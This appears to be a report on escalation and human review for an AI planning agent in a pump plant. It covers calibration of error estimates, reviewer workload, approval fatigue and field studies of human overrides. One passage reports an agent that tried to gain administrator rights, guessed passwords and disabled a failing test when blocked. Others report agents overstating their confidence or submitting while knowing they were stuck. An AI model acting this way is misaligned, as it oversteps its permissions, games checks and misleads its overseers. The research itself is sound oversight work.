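The simplest way to estimate p is from past results. If planners had to correct 12 of the agent's last 1,000 resequencings, a reasonable estimate for the next one is 1.2%. But the risk varies widely around this average, since moving one job on a quiet day is safer than moving five during a breakdown. To choose which cases to escalate, the plant needs a separate estimate for each decision.

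An agent could use its language model's own confidence estimates to decide, but these can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each proposed fix and estimated its chance of success. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The estimate and success rate were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's average estimate before any work had begun was 99%.

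#### Calibration

Probabilities of error are calibrated if they match how often errors occur, so that 5% of the orders given a 5% chance of error turn out wrong. A company can recalibrate a model by comparing the model's past estimates with the results and correcting new estimates accordingly. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard correction of this kind reduced GPT's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

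The estimates must separate good actions from bad ones as well as being well calibrated. GPT's estimates ranked a successful fix above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting the scale of the estimates doesn't change their ranking. If a model gives every task a 35% chance of success and 35% succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help decide which tasks a person should review.

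*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more optimistically that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking cases, but that they need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. It attributes the overconfidence to how people obtain the scores, since an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it.

Applying a low threshold also takes a lot of data. If the plant checks 500 orders and finds 7 wrong, the observed error rate is 1.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%. The plant cannot tell from this sample whether the true rate for such orders is above or below its 1.4% threshold.

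#### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to run the model several times on the same case and measure how often the answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method among others. If four of five runs choose the same job sequence, the plant might treat the case as moderately uncertain. This method detects random variation in the model's answers, but not an error that all the runs share, such as a wrong stock count.

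Different models can also make the same wrong prediction. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the work began, whether the attempt would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

#### A separate checking model

A separate model can look for faults in the agent's proposal. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by telling a reviewer to find bugs instead of judging whether a fix was correct. In one case, a small fix that added a field to a list failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out and gave it 25%.

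Across all tasks, looking for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost of each check rose from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad fixes, so it was no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on bad fixes, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

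In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) use a simple model to estimate confidence from measurements of an agent's entire run, instead of asking for an opinion on the result. Its estimates were better than those of the alternatives they tested on eight benchmarks. A plant could try this with its own logs, for example by testing whether runs with many failed lookups produce more bad orders.

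A final score also has to cover all the steps in a decision. Suppose an order takes five steps and each is right 99% of the time. The whole order goes wrong between 1% and 5% of the time, depending on whether the errors fall in the same orders or different ones. The threshold for the bearings, 1.4%, is within that range, so the reliability of each step is not enough to decide whether to escalate. Lin and colleagues make this point formally. In their experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

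#### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability. The plant would have the model score the options for past exceptions whose correct option is known. The software would then find the cutoff that 95% of the correct options reached. For a new exception, it would keep every option that reached the cutoff. After a small correction for sample size, the set contains the correct option at least 95% of the time on average, even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated. The agent could act if the set contained one option and escalate if it contained several.

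The guarantee holds only if new cases are statistically similar to past ones. A supplier's bankruptcy or a new product line can break that assumption, and so can the agent's own orders, if they change the stock levels it later faces. Lin and colleagues note that many methods for quantifying uncertainty assume that cases are independent and come from an unchanging source, which generally isn't true for agents that interact with their surroundings over several steps.

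The 95% is also an average over all cases, including the escalated ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 daily exceptions produce a set with one option. Up to 100 of the 2,000 sets can miss the correct option without breaking the guarantee. If all 100 are one-option sets, the agent is wrong in 10% of the decisions it makes alone. So the plant has to measure selective risk separately.

### Do agents escalate at the right time?

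DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded cases with two possible outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. For each case, they gave the model a simple statistical rule's accuracy on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted trend had them escalating more than half of their decisions even at perfect accuracy. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. The models were not told in these runs how serious an error would be, so a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often its agent escalates.

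The researchers measured each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type.

The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation. With this information and more reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 79% of cases, up from 62%, and GPT-5-mini in 87%, up from 65%. Training Qwen to work through the cost calculation brought it to almost 100%, including on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure again, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but at the same cost ratio it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The plant could do that arithmetic in a line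 of ordinary code, so it should put its effort into obtaining a good p.

#### Noticing that information is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice what they don't know. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asked about "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. The agent could ask a simulated human questions, but the human answered only if a question addressed one of these problems.

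Four models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks when they had all the information, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved between 1% and 39%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about 14% of the missing details, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

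*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is deliberately severe. The researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, and a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. A planning agent's guesses would often be harmless. But the models' main failure was not noticing gaps, which would matter in a plant because an agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to escalate. On the benchmark's Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 has the best combined result, at about 28%.

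Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking questions and finishing tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to seek clarification asked for it on 86% of underspecified instructions. When fully specified instructions were included, it still misjudged whether to ask in 16% of cases.

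According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that in everyday use its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The finding doesn't show whether the agent asks about the right things.

#### Stopping when only a person can help

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had run into an obstacle by placing faults in solvable programming tasks and recording 19,371 runs by eight models. In one run, the agent had to repair code in a folder it had no permission to change. By the fifth step, it had seen enough to know that only someone with higher privileges could help. But it kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights, and disabled the failing test before running out of steps.

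Where only outside help could solve the problem, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, yet in 34.0% they continued until they used up their budget of 80 steps. Adding a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that share to 6.7%. Unsafe requests after the evidence was available, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.9% to 0.7% of runs. The tool also led agents to escalate a few times when a retry would have cleared the problem.

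One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor outside the agent that recognised the pattern of evidence and prompted a review of the remaining work. On a separate set of tasks, the share that succeeded once the environment worked again rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. An agent therefore needs a clear way to escalate, and the company shouldn't rely on the model alone to use it.

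A person also needs more time to decide when the escalation message is incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that the agents almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of the messages only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. At the plant, a planner who has to find out whether the agent already cancelled the old bearing order will spend more than $5 worth of time.

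### Triggers that need no probability

Because estimates of p are often poor, the plant should also have rules that send certain decisions to a person regardless of the model's confidence. The $1,000 spending limit already does this, and a rule for irreversible actions, such as scrapping parts, could do the same.

An agent should hand the decision to a person when data is missing or conflicting and it can't resolve the problem itself. If the supplier's email gives Thursday for the delivery and the purchasing system gives Tuesday, ordinary software can detect the conflict by comparing the dates. When information is missing, the agent may be able to find it without a person's help.

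Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how the value of searching declines. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plant's records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three. In their model, an agent with no other work left does best by using thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask.

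Unfamiliar situations need their own rule, because past error rates are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle them. The software can escalate the first order for a new part, the first order from a new supplier, or an order larger than any in the past two years. These checks are crude, but they don't depend on the model detecting that something is new.

Repeated failures are easy to count. In tests by Chen and colleagues, some faults disappeared after one or two retries, while others never did. The plant could let the agent retry a failed connection twice and then escalate to a person. Before retrying an order, the agent would have to check whether an earlier attempt had gone through.

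A rule outside the model can make the final decision to hand off, even when the model supplies some of the signals. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the conversation trigger a proposed handoff to a human. A fixed rule then determines whether the handoff happens, based on counts of earlier clarifications and requests for a person.

### When nobody answers in time

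The delay cost d depends on how soon someone is likely to answer. Suppose a planner normally answers within an hour and each hour of delay costs $15. If the agent escalates at night and waits eight hours, d rises to $120, and the threshold for the $2,000 order rises from 1.4% to 8.9%. Under the formula, the agent would then place riskier orders simply because nobody is there to check them.

Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are scarce. Adjusting thresholds this way makes sense for small, reversible actions. For larger ones, the plant should look for an alternative to having the agent act alone or wait all night.

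While an agent waits for an answer, it can often continue with parts of the task that don't depend on it. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the agent can do this, and can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Having other work to do can make it worthwhile to ask sooner, since the person may reply before the agent needs the information. At the plant, the agent could ask at 6:00 whether a customer would accept a split delivery, and compare suppliers' prices in the meantime.

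When several agents share one person, the order of their questions also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each agent separately can always be optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method compares tasks in pairs to estimate how much each would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes people always answer correctly and the system has the correct probabilities of finding information, so savings in a real plant are likely to be smaller.

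Every escalation needs a deadline, a second person to contact, and a default for when neither person answers. The company should choose the default in advance for each type of action. If an action went to a person because it was expensive or irreversible, silence should not count as approval, since the agent could then exceed its spending limit whenever the planners were in a meeting. The agent can make a cheap, reversible change if nobody answers by the deadline, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

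For most other decisions, the default when no one answers should keep as many options open as possible. Suppose the second supplier is the only workable source of the bearings and its order desk closes at noon. The agent escalates the $1,800 purchase to a planner at 6:00 and to the production manager at 10:00. If neither has answered by 11:30, it asks the supplier to hold 400 sets for a day without charge. If the supplier refuses, the agent leaves the order unplaced, resequences other jobs within its limits, and marks the pump order as at risk.

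Leaving things as they are isn't always safe. If an agent controls a cooling plant and the temperature is rising, waiting for a person to answer could damage equipment. The default should then be the fallback controller, which can increase cooling by a fixed rule until the person responds.

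## What can people review when there are thousands of decisions a day?

A planner can read one of the agent's proposals in two minutes, but checking it against the stock record and the supplier's message takes about four. At that rate, reviewing all 2,000 of the pump plant's daily proposals would take 133 hours, or about 17 planners' shifts. If the plant has two planners for this work (another invented number), they have 16 hours a day between them, enough to review 240 proposals, or 12% of the total.

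If the agent escalates 10% of the exceptions, the 200 reviews take up 83% of the planners' time. At 12%, reviews take up all of their time. At 13%, the backlog grows by 20 cases a day and reaches 100 after a five-day week.

### Why waiting times climb before the planners are fully busy

Two planners can finish 30 reviews an hour. When the agent escalates 10% of exceptions, an average of 25 cases arrive each hour, so the planners can reduce a backlog by only five cases an hour. If a machine breaks down and adds 30 escalations, they need six hours to clear them. At an escalation rate of 11.5%, they can reduce the backlog by only 1.25 cases an hour, and the same breakdown takes 24 working hours, or three days, to clear. Another machine has probably failed by then. Planners can't use quiet hours to get ahead for busy ones, because they can't review cases that haven't arrived.

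The table shows average waits with two reviewers, calculated using a standard queueing formula. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random during an eight-hour shift and that review times vary widely around four minutes.

| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Planners' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 120 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 10% | 200 | 83% | 9 minutes |
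| 11% | 220 | 92% | 21 minutes |
| 11.5% | 230 | 96% | 45 minutes |
| 12% | 240 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 11.5% increases the number of reviews by 15% and makes the wait five times as long. Waits in a real plant would probably be even longer, because one late truck can cause a dozen exceptions in the same minute. Longer waits also raise the escalation threshold.

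The plant should therefore keep its planners' workload well below their capacity. If that isn't possible, it can widen the agent's limits, hire another planner, or shorten each review. Shortening reviews is the cheapest option but the most dangerous, because planners can do it by checking less.

### Approving is not the same as deciding

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer proposes with too little checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Approval fatigue is a loss of care that sets in as a person approves one case after another. It mostly affects later reviews, whereas automation bias can affect even the first.

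Both are easy to understand from the planner's side. If the agent is right in 97% of cases, a planner who has just approved 30 good proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be good too. A careful check usually finds nothing wrong.

Approving also takes less thought than deciding. Suppose the agent proposes buying the late bearings from the second supplier, and the planner clicks "Approve" after checking that the price and quantity are correct. A planner who had to choose between suppliers would be more likely to remember that the second supplier had failed an inspection.

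Reviewers can't tell from a log of approvals how much thought went into them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommends prices for clearance sales and managers make the final decision. When a manager accepted a recommended price, the researchers could not tell whether the manager already had that price in mind or switched to it after seeing the recommendation.

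People with more decisions to review may reject either more or fewer of the software's proposals. Zara's managers priced each category of products every week, and the winter 2010 sale began with more than 200 categories. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional category in a product group raised the chance that a manager would reject the software's price by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 39%. In franchise countries, each additional category lowered that chance by 1.5 points, from an average of 54%, though the evidence for this effect was weaker. Some busy managers apparently went back to their earlier rule of thumb, while others accepted the software's prices.

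Forecasting meetings may show fatigue more directly. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report a consultant's observation that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts presented early on. Later they tire, feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, and accept the rest with little scrutiny. This is an anecdote, but a company could easily check it by comparing its override rates by time of day.

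If fatigue is strong enough, planners can catch more errors by reviewing fewer cases. In the earlier example, the plant's 2,000 exceptions contained 63 errors, 40 of them among the 200 hardest cases. If planners review everything and miss 80% of the errors, they catch about 13 and each spend more than ten hours. If they review only the 200 hardest cases and miss 30% of those 40 errors, they catch 28 and each spend about half an hour.

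#### How programmers approve an agent's actions

The largest measurements of how people handle approvals come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and through its public API.

By default, Claude Code users must approve every action, but they can turn on automatic approval. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The share rises to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who have used it around ten times.

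*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* interprets this as experienced users switching from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to avoid approval fatigue. But part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product. Experienced users may also give the agent more ambitious tasks, which would create more occasions to interrupt it. Neither rate measures how many bad actions got through, so the figures can't show whether experienced users supervise the agent better.

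The method is also harder to use in a plant. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a programmer can watch a typical one from start to finish and then test the code. The pump plant's agent would resolve about four exceptions a minute throughout the shift, which is too many for anyone to follow live, and a planner can't test a purchase order by running it.

Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs are also growing. Among the longest 0.1% of its turns, the length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who comes back after 45 minutes has a series of actions to review at once, and the later ones may depend on a mistake in the first.

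### How far deployed agents run before a person steps in

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they use them. They surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilots.

Of these deployed agents, 68% ran fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. One team's agent, for example, always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict checks on anything that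 left it.

The numbers are rough. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps, so chance alone could move the 68% by about 12 points either way. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, Berkeley events and an industry meetup, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Models have also improved considerably since 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

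A single decision can also take several steps. Looking up a stock level, comparing two suppliers and writing an order might count as three steps towards one purchase. If each decision takes about five steps, an agent that stops for approval every five steps is asking for approval of every decision.

At the pump plant, that would bring back the 133 hours of daily reviews. Most of the surveyed agents avoid this problem because the person who asked for the work can check the result. About 93% work for human users, more than half of them the company's own employees, so the reviewing is spread over everyone who uses the agent. A planning agent reacts to late trucks and broken machines instead of requests, so no user is waiting to read its answer, and the same two planners must do all the checking.

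Several of the interviewed teams reduced the need for review by limiting the damage a mistake could do. One agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but can't change the running systems. Others can write changes, but only in a test environment, where rules check the work before it reaches production. Fifteen of the 20 agents can work without anyone waiting for them, and some process their requests in hourly or nightly batches. A plant could also batch reorders that aren't urgent, so its planners could review them at a quiet time.

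### Do overrides improve routine decisions?

Reviewing decisions is worth the time only if people's changes improve them. Researchers have tested this for decades in forecasting, shops and warehouses, mostly with software much simpler than today's AI agents. But the people studied were doing ordinary work, and many of them, like the plant's planners, faced large numbers of small decisions.

#### Small changes and optimism

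For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts and the actual sales from four supply-chain companies. Software made each forecast, and planners could then adjust it. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments helped far more than upward ones.

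In their earlier article on the same research, Fildes and Goodwin explain that a large change takes some courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Forecasters therefore make one only when they know something important, such as the date of a promotion. Many small changes looked like attempts to show that they were still doing their job. The food manufacturer's staff adjusted 91% of their forecasts, and the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on review meetings.

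Upward changes tended to be too optimistic. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward changes moved the forecast in the wrong direction. All adjustments together reduced the average percentage error at these companies by 3.6 points. Allowing only downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same data, so a company that introduced such a rule should expect a smaller gain, and it would also lose the upward changes that were right.

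The retailer's forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, while the software was estimating the most likely demand. This difference made the forecasters' results look terrible, with their upward changes raising the average error from 32% to 65%. An audit could make a good planner look bad for the same reason. If the agent minimises cost and the planner protects a loyal customer, their decisions will differ even when both are sound.

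#### Old habits at Zara

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara tied managers' pay to revenue, so they had a financial reason to follow good advice. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted the recommended price in only 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4% in franchise countries.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace many of these overrides to the managers' previous rule, which was to mark a product down if it would otherwise not sell out by the end of the sale. The software maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. It often recommended no price change, and managers cut the price anyway. The longer a product's stock was likely to last, the more often they overrode the recommendation.

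This is fairly good evidence that managers were repeating an old habit instead of adding new information, since the software already had the stock levels. It is weaker evidence about money, because the study explains why managers overrode the software but included no experiment to measure what each override cost.

#### A field experiment on overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report such an experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. A car parts retailer used software that flagged products for removal from its stores, and its merchants could override it to keep them. For each product, the company randomly chose about 15% of the stores in which to follow the software and followed the merchants in the rest. Because the choice was random, the difference in profit between the two groups measures the effect of the overrides.

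The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that more of the cars that use it are reaching the age when it wears out. For an old part, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

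#### Costs the software had left out

Supermarket managers did better in research by van Donselaar and colleagues (2010). *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of item and store in five stores of one chain. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, against the ordering system's recommendations. The system did not account for the cost of handling deliveries in the store or the extra sales that come from fuller shelves.

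The researchers then built an ordering method that imitated the managers. It outperformed them, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same amount of stock. The managers' knowledge was useful, but they applied it less consistently than software could.

Store managers don't always have such good reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), an abstract of a field experiment, describes managers who postponed orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it didn't, and treats behavioural biases as a cause. An outsider reading the order log could hardly tell these managers from those avoiding a busy day, because both ordered at times the system had not recommended.

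Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba also changed the software's instructions for two kinds of reason. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from instructions on which box to use and how to fill it for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed them down. Sun and colleagues distinguish "information deviations", in which workers use information the algorithm lacks, such as that an item bends, to find a better solution, from "complexity deviations", in which they avoid a solution that is hard to carry out, such as a box that closes only if every item goes in at the right angle.

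The company then changed the algorithm to account for these deviations and tested it on randomly assigned orders. Sun and colleagues report that among targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The company could learn even from complexity deviations, because instructions are poor if people can't easily follow them.

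#### How much a person has to know

A second experiment in the spare-parts trade had the opposite result to the first. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the software.

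There is some sense in having people correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, since a merchant may know that demand will rise without knowing how much stock is best for 2,000 stores. But the two experiments can't separate the effect of changing inputs from the effect of the task, because one was about removing flagged products and the other was about forecasting demand.

The web appendix to the second experiment gives a precise condition for when a change helps. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change that a person makes to it. The variance of the final error, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

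var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Every change adds var(η), whether or not it is a good one, so the total falls only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

A planner who knows something useful can therefore still make the forecasts worse. Suppose the pump plant's forecast for a part is always either 10 units too high or 10 too low, and a planner moves it by 10 units up or down. The error disappears if she chooses the right direction, but if she chooses the wrong one it doubles to 20, and its square rises from 100 to 400. She has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error, so a planner who is right 70% of the time increases it. If the plant cares only about the average size of the error, being right more than half the time is enough, but large errors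 usually do disproportionate damage because they stop production.

The merchants passed this test. Kesavan and colleagues calculate that their changes added a variance of 2,361 and that the covariance was −2,065, so the total variance fell by about 1,768. The merchants cut the average squared error by more than half for products whose sales were growing, but hardly changed it for established products. As in the first experiment, people were most useful where the software had little history to learn from.

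### Making a limited number of reviews count

The pump plant can't review most of its decisions, and the override studies suggest that it shouldn't try. It still has to choose which decisions its planners see, what information they get with each one, and how to find problems in the rest.

#### Review by exception

Under review by exception, software handles ordinary cases, and people look only at unusual or important ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

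The second spare-parts experiment offers the best evidence for choosing which cases to review by their value. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the previous year's gross margin and divided them into ten equal groups. Merchants' changes to the top two groups produced 97% of the total profit gain, and their changes to the top three produced 107%. The figure exceeds 100% because changes to some low-margin products lost money. The company could therefore have earned slightly more by letting merchants review only the top 30% of products instead of all of them.

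The researchers found these groups after the experiment, so a company choosing them in advance might do less well. The 24 merchants may also have taken more care with profitable products because they had more to gain. That would strengthen the case for concentrating on those products, since people who are short of time will neglect some products whatever the company decides.

The pump plant might similarly ask planners not to change an order by less than 10%, because small changes mostly wasted time in the forecasting companies. The rule would have exceptions, such as an order that is one bearing short of a complete set.

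#### Grouping similar cases

One cause often produces many exceptions. If a truck carrying 20 kinds of parts is late, the planner can decide once whether to wait for it and apply that decision to every affected order. Suppose half of the plant's 200 daily escalations come from ten such causes, and the escalations from each cause take 10 minutes to review as a group. The planners would then need 500 minutes a day for review instead of 800, and the share of their time in use would fall from 83% to 52%.

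Grouping also hides differences. Zara's managers grouped products by giving them the same price, which left fewer decisions for the following weeks, but company rules didn't let them separate the products again during the sale. The 2008 pilot showed that managers had been merging prices too quickly and that a wider range of prices earned more revenue. At the pump plant, 19 of the 20 orders on the late truck might be able to wait, while the other one holds up a hospital's water pump. The software should list the cases that differ most from the rest of the group, and planners should be able to remove any of them from the group.

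#### Giving the reason

An escalated case should come with the reason the agent escalated it, such as a price above the spending limit or two conflicting delivery dates. Without a reason, the planner has to search for the problem and may find the wrong one.

A number is more useful when people can compare it with another. Zara first added its revenue measure to the pricing software's screen, but this had no clear effect on how often managers accepted recommendations. A year later, it also showed each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the change in countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations changed the most, while those who had accepted the most became slightly less likely to accept them.

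Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not randomise this change, because Zara introduced it everywhere at once. Acceptance is also the wrong goal for a planner who is supposed to catch errors. The pump plant could use the same idea neutrally by showing what the last five orders of the same bearings cost, so that a bad price is as easy to spot as a good one.

People should give reasons too when they override the agent. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that nobody change a forecast without recording why. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. A planner could pick a reason from a short list, such as "quality problem" or "customer asked for it", in a few seconds. If "quality problem" appears 30 times in a month for the same supplier, the plant can add the inspection results to the agent's data so that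 planners don't have to keep making the same override. Van Donselaar and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did much the same with shop orders and packages.

#### Random audits

If planners see only the cases that the agent escalates, the plant's staff learn nothing about the 1,800 that it handles alone. They can find out by checking a random sample of these decisions. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model to score the agent's answers, and experts then review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

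Suppose the pump plant's planners audit 25 decisions a day, which takes them 100 minutes. A planner can put an audit aside when an escalation arrives, so the audits barely lengthen the queue. If a faulty stock feed raises the agent's error rate from 1.3% to 5%, the 125 decisions audited in a week will contain about six errors instead of one or two, which is enough to justify an investigation.

Audits measure how often the agent goes wrong, but they are unlikely to catch any particular mistake. With 25 audits among 1,800 decisions, a single disastrous order has about a 1.4% chance of being in the sample. The plant could improve those odds by auditing one purchase in ten and one resequencing in a hundred. It would then have to weight the results to account for the different audit rates when estimating the overall error rate.

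The auditor should decide the case before seeing what the agent did. This takes longer than approving the agent's decision, but it keeps that decision from influencing the auditor, and 25 cases are few enough to make it practical. Some mistakes will still be impossible to detect that day. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents used in insurance whose errors are discovered only through later financial losses or delays for patients. The plant could review the same 25 decisions again a month later, when it knows whether the parts arrived and the pumps shipped on time.

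#### Inserted test errors

The plant can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by giving them proposals it knows are wrong. Airports similarly use software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage, to test screeners and keep them alert. If the plant inserts five faulty proposals a day among the 200 escalations, it has 100 results after 20 working days. If the reviewers miss 30, the true miss rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. The miss rate is q in the threshold formula, and without this test the plant would have to guess it.

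The test takes 20 minutes of review time a day. It can overstate how well planners review if the errors are too obvious, since planners who catch every misplaced decimal point may still miss an order sent to the wrong supplier named Weber. The errors should therefore resemble mistakes the agent has actually made. The purchasing system also has to block every test order, even those a planner approves, so that the plant doesn't buy goods that were ordered only as a test.

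Planners should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals, planners may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, including good orders, which will cost the plant money. A better use is to compare the miss rate at 9:00 with the rate at 16:00. If it doubles over the day, the plant can review the most expensive orders in the morning.

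## How does bounded autonomy work in production planning and rescheduling?

Much of the pump plant agent's work is changing the production schedule, which assigns jobs to machines and gives each job a start time. A job might be a batch of 50 pump housings that has to go through a lathe, a drill and a paint booth, in that order, before its due date. Each machine can work on only one job at a time, so jobs may have to wait. Planners often judge a schedule by its makespan, the time until the last job finishes, or by its lateness, the hours by which jobs miss their due dates.

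Even a small shop has a huge number of possible schedules. Six jobs can go through one machine in 720 orders. If each job has to visit six machines, the orders combine in about 140 quadrillion ways, although many are impossible to carry out.

A good schedule also goes out of date quickly. Aytug, Lawley and colleagues (2003), in *Executing production schedules in the face of uncertainties*, note that scheduling research has widely assumed that a shop can carry out a schedule exactly as written. Machine failures, quality problems and urgent orders can prevent this, as can workers whose incentives favor running the jobs differently. According to Aytug and colleagues, Henry Gantt, the engineer known for the Gantt chart, developed several kinds of chart and thought the most useful was the one on which people on the shop floor recorded why the plan had not worked.

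### When to reschedule

Rescheduling means changing a schedule that is already in use. A plant can do this at fixed intervals, after certain events, or both.

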